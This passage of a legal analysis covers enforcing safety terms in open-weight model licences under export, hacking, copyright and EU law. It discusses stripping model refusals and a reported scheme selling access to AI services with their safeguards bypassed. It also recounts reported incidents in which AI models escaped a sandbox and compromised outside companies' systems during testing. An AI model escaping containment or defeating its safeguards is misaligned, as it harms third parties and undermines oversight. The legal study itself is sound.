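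In testimony to a congressional committee in February 2026, BIS questioned whether the penalties are high enough to deter violations and acknowledged that the growing misuse of American technology was outpacing its resources (US Commerce Department, 2026). A bill that Representative Keith Self introduced in November 2025 would raise the maximum penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction (Office of Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025).

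The EAR reach further across borders than most of the law a developer could use itself. They still apply when a controlled item passes from one foreign owner to another, and the foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made abroad with American technology. If the Californian developer kept a model private and licensed it to a laboratory in France, the laboratory could need BIS's permission to pass it on. But once the model is public, it is no longer a controlled item. BIS could order the developer to take down the developer's own page, but copies would remain on other sites and on users' computers.

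### Weights first published in China

The day after Commerce's order to Anthropic, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and promoted it as a model any company could download and run on its own hardware, according to Lawfare. BIS could not stop that release because the weights came from China, and publication would have put them outside the EAR even if they had been American.

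Tech Policy Press reported in August 2026 that some US officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, to retaliate against Chinese labs for allegedly training on the output of American models. Export controls are poorly suited to this purpose because the models are entering the United States, not leaving it. The government could make it harder for the labs to get American chips or stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models, but the published weights would still be available.

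The Chinese government is better placed to prevent such releases because it has authority over the labs before they publish, but so far it has largely chosen not to use that authority. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, but also for security and controllability. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. China has restricted exports of AI software before. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports.

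In October 2026, China unexpectedly proposed new export controls on AI. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now. Start-ups and research institutions around the world depend on these models, so the threat gives China some leverage over them. This leverage is a reason to doubt that China would design its controls around the risks that safety terms address. The controls would also not affect models that have already been released, such as GLM-5.2, which would remain on computers around the world.

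## Whether removing safeguards or breaking terms is computer misuse

The main American hacking law protects computers, not models, and someone who runs downloaded weights is normally using their own computer. The law may therefore not cover getting a model to ignore its safeguards, although people often call that hacking. This matters because hacking is a crime in most countries, and the laws against it apply even to people who never accepted a licence. If removing safeguards counted as hacking, the stranger who copied the tax model could not legally strip out its refusals, even though he promised the developer nothing.

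### Two wrongs in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1984, protected only government computers and those holding national security or financial data. Congress later extended it, and it now protects practically any computer connected to the internet.

The Act's central provision covers two wrongs. Someone accesses a computer without authorisation if they have no right to use the system at all, for example if they get in by guessing a password. Someone exceeds authorised access if they may use part of the system but take information from a part that is closed to them. Both are crimes, and a victim can also sue. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that a victim who sues must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer in one of these two ways and obtained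 information from it, and that the victim lost at least $5,000 within a year.

For years, many courts held that people exceeded their authorised access if they used a website in a way its owner had forbidden. Under that approach, a company could bring a hacking claim against a user who breached its terms of service.

### How Van Buren ended claims based on terms alone

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. Officers were allowed to use the database only for police work, so prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with exceeding his authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's paper on the case, also titled *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), explains that a person who is allowed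 to obtain information for one purpose doesn't break the Act by obtaining it for another.

Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down inquiry", a person either can or cannot enter a system, and the same is true of each area within it, such as a folder or database. The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who break a website's terms, for example by using a false name on Facebook.

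*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that the Court did not say only a technical barrier can close a gate, so a written rule might still shut somebody out. Lawfare, however, notes a footnote suggesting that the test might depend on authentication, such as a password. This uncertainty makes little difference to most safety terms, because they don't shut anyone out. The Californian developer's weapons term lets people have the model but restricts what they do with it, which is the kind of rule that Van Buren broke. Henderson and Lemley conclude that nobody can now bring a CFAA claim based only on a breach of a public website's terms.

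### Weights on the user's own computer

Someone who downloads a model from its hosting site has permission to access the site's computers. When she later fine-tunes the model on her own laptop, she doesn't access anyone else's computer, and neither does someone who got the model second-hand. The developer would also struggle to prove a loss, since the Supreme Court indicated in *Van Buren* that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is concerned with technological harms such as corrupted files. Breaking the licence terms on one's own computer does the developer no such harm.

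Henderson and Lemley give the example of a user who removes the sexual-content filter from an image model and makes intimate images of people without their consent. They don't think the developer would have a CFAA claim, because the user misused a model they lawfully possessed and didn't break into anything. The people in the images may have other claims, but those wouldn't be based on hacking.

Downloading the weights can itself break the Act if the developer actually controls who can access them. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably wasn't access without authorisation, so downloading weights from an open page probably doesn't break the Act. Someone who downloads restricted weights with another person's access token is in a similar position to the defendant in *United States v. Nosal* (2016), whose associates used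 a colleague's login after their employer had revoked their own. Someone who gives a false employer on the request form has a better defence, because the developer chose to give them access, though on false information.

A developer can also withdraw permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the Act for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The Californian developer could therefore revoke a misbehaving user's access to its gated page and might have a claim if that user bypassed the block to download the next version, but it would have no claim over the copy already on the user's laptop.

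Trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's movable property, fails for a similar reason. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court required proof of injury to the property itself, in that case a computer system that had received unwanted emails. Running a model on someone else's machine does not affect the developer's servers.

### The argument that a safeguard is a gate

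Some scholars have suggested that a model's safeguards could themselves be a gate. On this point, Henderson and Lemley cite *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2019), by Evtimov, O'Hair and colleagues, and *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar. On this argument, if a developer has trained its model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, someone who defeats the refusal has gained access to a part of the model that was closed to them.

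Albert and colleagues consider hosted models, where the user sends prompts to someone else's server. A person with no right to use the service breaks the Act by accessing it. Whether a legitimate customer breaks the Act depends on what counts as an "area" of a language model. The examples in *Van Buren* were files, folders and databases, and a model has no such obvious divisions.

Parts of the *Van Buren* opinion suggest that a person must enter an off-limits area to be liable. A customer who words a request so that the model reveals confidential training data has not entered one, since they typed into the same box as everyone else. Albert and colleagues compare this customer to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into giving away a secret. But other parts of the opinion refer only to obtaining information located in an off-limits area, and on that reading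 the customer could be liable without entering one. Albert and colleagues therefore consider a violation plausible but not certain.

Another part of the Act punishes people who send code or commands to a computer in order to damage it, regardless of which areas of the computer they were allowed to access. But courts generally don't count leaked information as damage, so a prompt that only extracts a forbidden answer probably falls outside this part too.

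Henderson and Lemley think it is a stretch to call clever prompting "hacking", because the user doesn't break through a code restriction or fake a password. They think the same of altering downloaded weights, because the developer has already given the user access to the whole model. Researchers can even inspect which parts of the weights produce safe and unsafe answers.

This reply seems right for downloaded weights, partly because the Act protects computers and users don't need anyone else's permission to access their own laptops. Even if a court decided that a model has separate areas, the user would be entering an area of their own machine. The question is closer for hosted models. Companies have an incentive to push for the broader reading, and in 2024 OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT by using deceptive prompts to gather evidence for its copyright suit.

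The uncertainty matters most to researchers who test hosted models without the company's consent. The CFAA has no exemption for research. National Law Review reports that in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research if the researcher avoids harm and uses the results mainly to improve security. The department can change that policy at any time, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing. More than 350 researchers and other experts have signed a letter asking for legal protection, according to Albert and colleagues. A researcher who tests downloaded weights on her own computer avoids most of this risk, though she may still break the licence.

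### Stolen weights and stolen credentials

The CFAA is much more useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. An outsider who breaks into its servers and copies an unreleased model plainly accesses a computer without authorisation. Insiders are harder to prosecute under the CFAA. An engineer who opens the folder of weights as part of the job and copies them to sell is in much the same position as Van Buren, so prosecutors would probably charge trade secret theft instead. If the engineer was not authorised to open the folder, the CFAA applies.

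California's hacking law may cover more conduct. In *United States v. Christensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the law can cover a person who logs in with a valid password and then takes or uses the data improperly. The Californian developer could try this claim against its engineer, but not against someone who took a published model with permission.

Microsoft has used the CFAA against people who got round the safeguards on hosted models. On 19 December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft accused them of using stolen keys and custom software to break into computers running its Azure OpenAI service. The complaint also relied on copyright, trade mark and racketeering statutes, and on claims of trespass to chattels and interference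 with contracts.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group's members found customers' credentials exposed online, used them to enter accounts with several AI services, and altered what the services would do. They then sold access to other people, with instructions for making material such as sexual images of celebrities. The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators.

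There appears to have been no final judgment by December 2026. The early orders don't settle whether defeating a safeguard is hacking, because the stolen credentials alone were enough for a CFAA claim. A paying customer who defeated the same safeguards would have had a much better defence. A developer also couldn't get a similar order over published weights, because people can run them without credentials.

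The Act also applies when someone uses a model to attack other people's computers, regardless of whether the attacker accepted a licence, who owns the weights or how many times they changed hands. A first offence of intentionally damaging a computer can bring up to ten years in prison. If the stranger with the tax model used it for a cyberattack, he would commit a crime and the victim could sue him. The developer could sue him only if he had attacked its own systems.

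### When an AI agent enters the computer

An AI agent makes it harder to say who accessed a computer. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon objected to Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for a user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits, which would have let Amazon block them. In March 2026 a district judge called it a close case but ordered Perplexity to stop.

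On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and Smith reasoned that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers also never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and Perplexity probably did not. Smith added that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity, and that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

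The court did not decide whether a user has authorisation to send an agent into a site that bans agents. Nor did it decide whether an AI company could control an agent so closely that the company itself counts as accessing the site. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, which makes the dispute a matter of contract law.

If a user deliberately directs an open-weight agent to break into a bank's computers, the ruling suggests that the user is the person who accessed them. The developer who published the weights is even less involved in the break-in than Perplexity was in its users' shopping, because the developer sends the agent no instructions.

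This reasoning is weaker if no user asked the agent to break in. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes how OpenAI's models exploited a software flaw, escaped the sandbox meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic then disclosed that its models, which a configuration error had left connected to the internet, had compromised three companies' systems during testing.

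Ballard Spahr suggests that a company could be liable for recklessness if it deliberately disables an AI system's safeguards while leaving the system connected to outside networks. The same argument could apply to someone who strips the refusals from a downloaded model and lets it act online. Removing the safeguards would not be hacking, but it could become evidence against that person if the model later damaged another computer. However, this part of the Act requires reckless damage to result from intentional access without authorisation, so prosecutors would still have to show that the person intended the agent to enter the computer. That is hard to prove if nobody expected the agent to do so.

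### Section 1201 and locks on copyrighted works

American copyright law has its own rule against breaking digital locks, section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It bans circumventing measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption on a film, and bans tools made mainly for that purpose. For measures that only prevent copying or other infringing uses, it bans circumvention tools but not circumvention itself.

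Both rules apply only when a technical lock protects a copyrighted work. If weights have no copyright, section 1201 doesn't protect them, however well the developer encrypts them. It might still protect a lock on copyrighted code in the same download, but users can run the weights without that code.

Copyright in the weights would only partly help the developer. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a case about a World of Warcraft bot, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking an access control can violate section 1201 even if no copyright infringement follows. The developer would still have to show that its safeguard controls access to the weights. Lexmark failed on a similar point in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). It argued that a chip in its cartridges controlled access to the printer's software, because the printer would not run until it had authenticated the chip. The Sixth Circuit disagreed because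 anyone who bought a printer could read the software straight from its memory. Anyone who downloads a model can likewise read its weights, even if the model refuses certain questions.

A developer could argue instead that the protected work is text the model has memorised. Many developers train models not to recite copyrighted books, so someone who removes that training might seem to bypass a technical protection on those books. Henderson and Lemley doubt this argument would succeed. Users can accidentally disable the training through ordinary customisation, and anyone who copies the weights gets whatever text they contain without having to overcome a refusal. The developer would also have to admit that its model contains the books.

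Researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201, and the Justice Department supported the idea. In 2024 the Office recommended against an exemption because it thought none was needed. Henderson and Lemley report that, in the Office's view, bypassing a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning a model in a way that avoids them, isn't circumvention under section 1201. That view doesn't bind the courts, but a defendant would cite it.

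### The UK Computer Misuse Act

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. British courts have been more willing than the US Supreme Court to let workplace rules decide what a person may access. In *DPP v Bignell* (1998), a court acquitted two police officers who had obtained car details from a police computer for private reasons, a result similar to the later one in *Van Buren*. But in 1999 the House of Lords criticised part of that reasoning in a case about an American Express employee. She could open any customer's account on her computer, but her employer had authorised her to open only those assigned to her. The Lords held that opening the others was unauthorised.

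Under the British Act, authority depends on who is entitled to control access to the program or data. A developer might argue that it is still entitled to control access to weights on someone else's laptop. This argument is a little stronger than its American equivalent, because the Act's test covers the data as well as the machine. It still seems weak if the developer has no property right in the weights and its licence lets people keep and run them.

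The larger difference concerns people who supply tools. Section 3A of the British Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used to commit computer misuse. The CFAA bans trafficking in passwords but has no equally broad ban on supplying hacking tools. Someone in Manchester who strips a model's refusals and advertises it as a hacking assistant could commit the section 3A offence before anyone uses the model in an attack, whether or not that person has a licence. A researcher who publishes a similar model to study refusals has a better defence, but prosecutors could still argue that the researcher believed misuse was likely.

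### The Budapest Convention and extradition

Both countries belong to the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires members to criminalise access to a computer system "without right". Its rule on tools is narrower than section 3A. It covers only programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, requires an intention that someone use them for it, and excludes authorised testing. A general-purpose model without refusals would often fall outside that rule because it has many lawful uses.

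These laws apply across borders better than a licence does. The CFAA covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. The British Act applies if either the offender or the target computer was in the UK, and it can apply to a British national who acts abroad if the conduct is also a crime there. The Convention makes computer offences extraditable between members when both countries can punish them with a year or more in prison. A member that refuses to extradite someone because they are its citizen must, if asked, refer the case to its own prosecutors.

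Extradition can still fail. In 2018 the High Court in London refused to extradite Lauri Love, whom American prosecutors accused of hacking government agencies. It cited his health and the possibility of trying him in England. Iran, China and Vietnam have not joined the Convention, so the Convention would help American prosecutors with only one of the four defendants Microsoft named, the one in the United Kingdom. None of these arrangements helps a developer whose only complaint is that a foreign company removed a safeguard from published weights, because breaking a licence isn't a crime and no country will extradite anyone for it.

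## Laws that require licence terms or bind users directly

A legislature can bind people who never accepted a licence, whether or not anyone owns copyright in the weights. It can require developers to include safety terms, impose duties on users directly, or punish a harmful use regardless of what the licence says. But public officials enforce these laws and choose which cases to bring, and developers generally can't sue under them.

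### California's rule on marking AI output

The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 has much the same purpose as the Californian developer's watermark term. It applies to providers, meaning people or companies that make generative AI systems available to the public in California. Their systems must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio they produce, as far as technically feasible. The mark identifies the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The Act doesn't require a mark in text, so it doesn't support the watermark term if the developer's model only produces text.

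The original text of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* required providers to make licensees agree by contract to keep the system able to add the mark. A provider that learned a licensee had removed this ability had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. These rules covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed their start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

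The contract rule lasted less than two months before an amendment, Senate Bill 1000, replaced it with immediate effect on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026). In June the bill still required providers to write the duty into their licences (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000*, 2026). The final version requires them only to notify licensees of their duties under the Act. It also removes the threshold of a million users, so the Act now covers small developers.

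If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee who receives the notice must restore the marking or stop using and sharing the system, including copies and modified versions. The licensee must also tell the provider within 96 hours which it did. Providers report licensees who don't comply to the state's attorney general, but they have no duty to monitor or investigate anyone.

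A developer seems better off sending the notice. The amendment dropped the rule that a licensee must stop after losing the licence, and the new duty to stop depends on the notice. A developer that only ended the authorisation would have to rely on its own licence, which may give it little power if copyright does not protect the weights.

The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for a provider, so a month of unmarked output could cost $150,000. The daily rule doesn't mention licensees or sites that host models, so one of those companies might accept a single $5,000 penalty. The amendment removed a clause that let officials seek an injunction against licensees, but they might still get one under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

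### Whether the duty reaches a second-hand user

Suppose someone downloads the developer's image-generating model, removes the marking and re-uploads the model under Apache 2.0, and a stranger downloads that version. The Act doesn't define "licensee". If the developer's licence offers rights directly to everyone who gets a copy, officials could argue that the stranger is a licensee. He could reply that he accepted no licence and didn't need one. If a court agreed, he could use the model privately without breaking the Act.

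His position changes if he modifies the model and publishes the result. The Act treats anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible system as a provider. Before the amendment, he would also have needed more than a million users to count as one. Now he might have to mark the output himself and either offer a free tool for checking the marks or direct people to someone else's. No court appears to have decided whether compressing or lightly fine-tuning a model amounts to producing a system.

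From 1 January 2027, sites that let Californians download models must not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the mark. This will give the developer's complaints more force, because a site that receives good evidence that a model doesn't add the mark can no longer claim it didn't know. The site might argue that section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws, protects it. It might also argue that weights alone don't mark anything. The original Stable Diffusion code, for example, added its watermark in a separate step, which users could skip by deleting one line.

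From the same date, social networks and other platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to detect such marks and show them to users. They also must not knowingly strip the marks, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). These duties make the marks more useful, but they don't stop a user from removing one before posting an image.

### When modifying a model brings duties in the EU

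The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission, most of the duties fall on the provider that places the model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing them on the market.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document how it trained and tested the model, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce serious risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents.

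Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Because computing power grows with the amount of training data, someone modifying a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would have to train it on about five trillion more, whereas the tax business used a few thousand documents.

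Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than this, so the test rarely covers the people whom the safeguards term is meant to restrain. The Commission could still pursue some of them, because the computing figure is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model plausibly increases its systemic risk. Anyone who became the provider of such a model would have to notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties. For a less powerful model, the modifier's duties would cover only the modification.

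A licence can also affect who counts as the provider. If a developer's licence clearly excludes the EU, including use in products intended for sale there, and another company sells such a product there anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The clause therefore has an effect under public law even if the developer cannot enforce it as a contract. Meta's exclusion for its multimodal Llama 4 models may not qualify, because it lets people in the EU use products that other companies build on those models.

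### Keeping the open-source exemption

A developer can avoid some of the duties by publishing the weights, with information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence. It then doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the summary of training content are still required, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

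The Open Source Initiative rejects any restriction on use, but the Commission's guidelines allow terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The Californian developer's weapons term should qualify. Its pass-on term should also qualify, since the guidelines let a licence require anyone who redistributes the model to do so under the same or comparable terms.

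The safeguards and watermark terms are less certain to qualify. The guidelines require a right to modify the model freely, and where they allow safety terms, they mention only restrictions on use. Wording that instead requires public services to filter and label their output, which reduces the preemption risk in the United States, would be safer here too.

Commercial restrictions are more likely to disqualify a developer from the exemption. Under the guidelines, an exempt licence can't ban commercial use or require companies with many users to get a separate licence, as Meta's Llama licences do above 700 million monthly users. Developers can verify users for security reasons before giving them access, if they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country. But the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, treat most other uses of personal data as payment, which ends the exemption.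 A developer that keeps records of who accepted its terms should therefore not use them for marketing.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a developer could follow them and still lose the exemption. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

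The AI Act also has a watermarking rule, which requires providers of AI systems, including open-source ones, to make the systems' text, image, video and audio output detectable as AI-generated. The rule applies from 2 December 2026, according to Mayer Brown. But a private user who strips the marking from downloaded weights doesn't break the rule, because the duty falls on the provider.

### The EU ban on tools for sexual images

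On the same date, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from releasing a system intended for this purpose. It also bars them from releasing a general system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images "without requiring significant technical modification" unless they have adopted adequate safeguards.

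Under that wording, a regulator could argue that removing an image model's safeguards isn't a significant modification if anyone can do it with a short script. The developer would have a better defence if it had removed sexual images from the training data, because users would then need to teach the model something new. The recitals mention data cleaning as a possible safeguard. They also state that what a provider can reasonably do about later misuse depends on how it released the system, including whether the release was open source.

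AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated systems, had warned in April that a ban could go beyond its aim, particularly for open-source AI. The final text partly meets that concern by taking the safeguards and the method of release into account. According to its recitals, the ban on child abuse material should also not prevent legitimate tests of whether a system complies, where national law allows them.

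The ban also forbids deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system, from using any system to make the banned images, whatever licence they accepted and however they got the model. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so national criminal law has to deal with them. The ban also applies only to AI systems, and under the Act, a model without an interface or other components is not a system. A person who uploads only an adapter file might therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover it.

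The Act can apply to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. For small companies, the limit is the lower of those two amounts, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*.

### Criminal laws that ignore the licence

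In 2024, US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children. The model's RAIL licence forbade using it to exploit or harm minors, but prosecutors didn't need to prove that he had accepted it. They relied on a federal law against obscene images of children, which applies even if no real child appears in them.

The US Constitution limits how far such laws can go. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on images that merely appear to show children in sexual situations. In February 2025 the judge in Anderegg's case dismissed the possession charge, reasoning that people have a right to keep obscene material at home if it involves no real child. He let the production and distribution charges proceed, and the government appealed against the dismissal. A licence can still forbid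 private conduct that a US legislature may be unable to punish.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable adults without their consent, including realistic fakes. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act does not punish making these images, and its removal duty does not cover the models that produce them.

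Officials can sometimes use older laws against "nudification" tools. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several nudification websites in 2024 under California's unfair competition law. According to his complaint, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites, such sites received more than 200 million visits in six months. This approach works against a business with a website and customers, but would be harder to use against an anonymous person who shares a free model.

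In Britain, making an indecent image of a child has been a crime since the 1990s even if the image only looks like a photograph. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. In the Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, the government proposed up to five years in prison for possessing, making or supplying an AI model designed or adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse. Under this proposal, someone who got such a model from another person and knowingly kept it could commit a crime without ever running it. The government later proposed allowing authorised testers to check whether models can make these images.

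The weapons term also overlaps with criminal law. In the United States, developing a biological weapon can bring a life sentence, whether or not the person used AI. Another federal statute punishes people who teach others to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction. Prosecutors must prove that the teacher either intended the information to be used for a violent crime or knew that a particular recipient planned one. Someone who publicly uploads a model without refusals would usually not meet either condition.

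### Conditions on government purchases

Governments can also impose safety terms as customers. An agency negotiates its contract with a known supplier, so there is little doubt that the supplier agreed to the terms. The agency can also require the supplier to pass them on to subcontractors. It could demand that a supplier not remove a model's refusals and that it record how people use the model, even if the developer released the weights under the MIT licence, which has no safety terms. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

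So far, proposals about open weights have focused on where a model comes from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called using them a security risk, warned that removing them later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

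If the government adopts the recommendation, the rule would apply to companies that accepted no safety terms from a Chinese developer. But it would be a poor substitute for those terms, because it would exclude a Chinese model with strong safeguards while permitting an American one whose refusals someone had removed. A contractor may not know where its model came from, because people fine-tune models, rename them and attach new licences. The rule would also need to define how much of a Chinese model must remain before a derivative counts as Chinese.

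A company that doesn't work for the government or run sensitive infrastructure could ignore the restriction. But large contractors might stop using the models in all their work, because keeping separate systems for government work is expensive.

### The dispute over who should set the rules

Henderson and Lemley think legislation rather than private terms should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. They object that private terms deter good-faith research and restrain competition. Lawmakers can also include exceptions for research instead of leaving each company to decide whether to allow it. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers would lose some means of preventing misuse under this approach.

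The weakness of this view is that legislatures are slow, as the history of California's marking law shows, and often can't agree. Courts can also strike laws down. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled against two California laws on deceptive election content, one because it conflicted with section 230 and the other on free-speech grounds. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

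Supporters of RAIL licences can reply that a developer can forbid a new kind of misuse on the day it releases a model. A licence can also cover conduct that is lawful but harmful, such as presenting unchecked medical advice as reliable or letting a chatbot pass as a person where the law allows it. The First Amendment restricts governments much more than it restricts private contracts. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the amendment didn't prevent a man from suing newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret, because the law on promises applies to everyone.

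Developers can drop safety terms as quickly as they add them, and NVIDIA dropped its guardrail clause. Licences can also forbid lawful conduct, which is a reason for suspicion because developers are unelected and may confuse their commercial interests with the public's. Without lawsuits to enforce them, these bans may mostly restrain people who were already inclined to be careful.

Legislation seems better for harms that lawmakers can define clearly and that anyone with a copy can easily cause, such as making sexual images of children. Licences are more useful where the harm is new or depends heavily on context, but they bind only people who accepted them. California's amended law combines the two, because the developer's notice to a licensee triggers a duty that the state can enforce without relying on copyright. Enforcement still depends on the developer finding out who disabled the marking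 and a public lawyer deciding that a $5,000 penalty is worth pursuing.

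## Proving a breach, choosing a remedy and enforcing it abroad

A developer who suspects a breach usually starts with almost no evidence, because downloaded weights run on the user's machine and send no data back to the developer. If a company fine-tunes the model for an arms maker on its own servers, the developer will probably never find out unless an employee reveals it or the police seize the machines.

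The Californian developer can often prove a breach of its pass-on term or safeguards term, because anyone can read the licence label on a re-uploaded model, or download a published model and check whether it still refuses dangerous requests. A breach of the weapons term is the most serious of the four but tends to leave the least public evidence.

McDuff and colleagues argue that tools for tracking whether people obey use restrictions are urgently needed, and warn that people may otherwise become cynical about these licences. Existing tools only test whether a suspect model or text came from the developer's model. Even if it did, the developer still has to prove what the suspect did with the model.

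### Recognising a model from its weights

When a suspect has published weights, the developer can compare them with its own. An exact comparison fails if even one number has changed, so researchers look for statistical patterns that survive modification. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so when each model's weights are treated as one long vector, the original and its descendant point in nearly the same direction. Their similarity score is therefore close to 1, compared with close to 0 for unrelated models.

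*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that samples weights from the same positions in two models, reading a few hundred megabytes instead of a whole file of about 15 gigabytes. A heavily compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other measurements. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and made no false match in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. The test was small, and zero errors in 107 independent trials would still be consistent with a true error rate of almost 3 percent. Even so, the tool would probably recognise both the tax business's model and the compressed version the stranger made from it.

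Someone who wants to hide a model's origin has several options. Rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour defeats most of the four measurements, although one is designed to resist this. The tool found no match for a model built by adding layers to an existing one. It also can't detect distillation, which means training a new model on an old one's answers, because the new model inherits none of the old one's weights.

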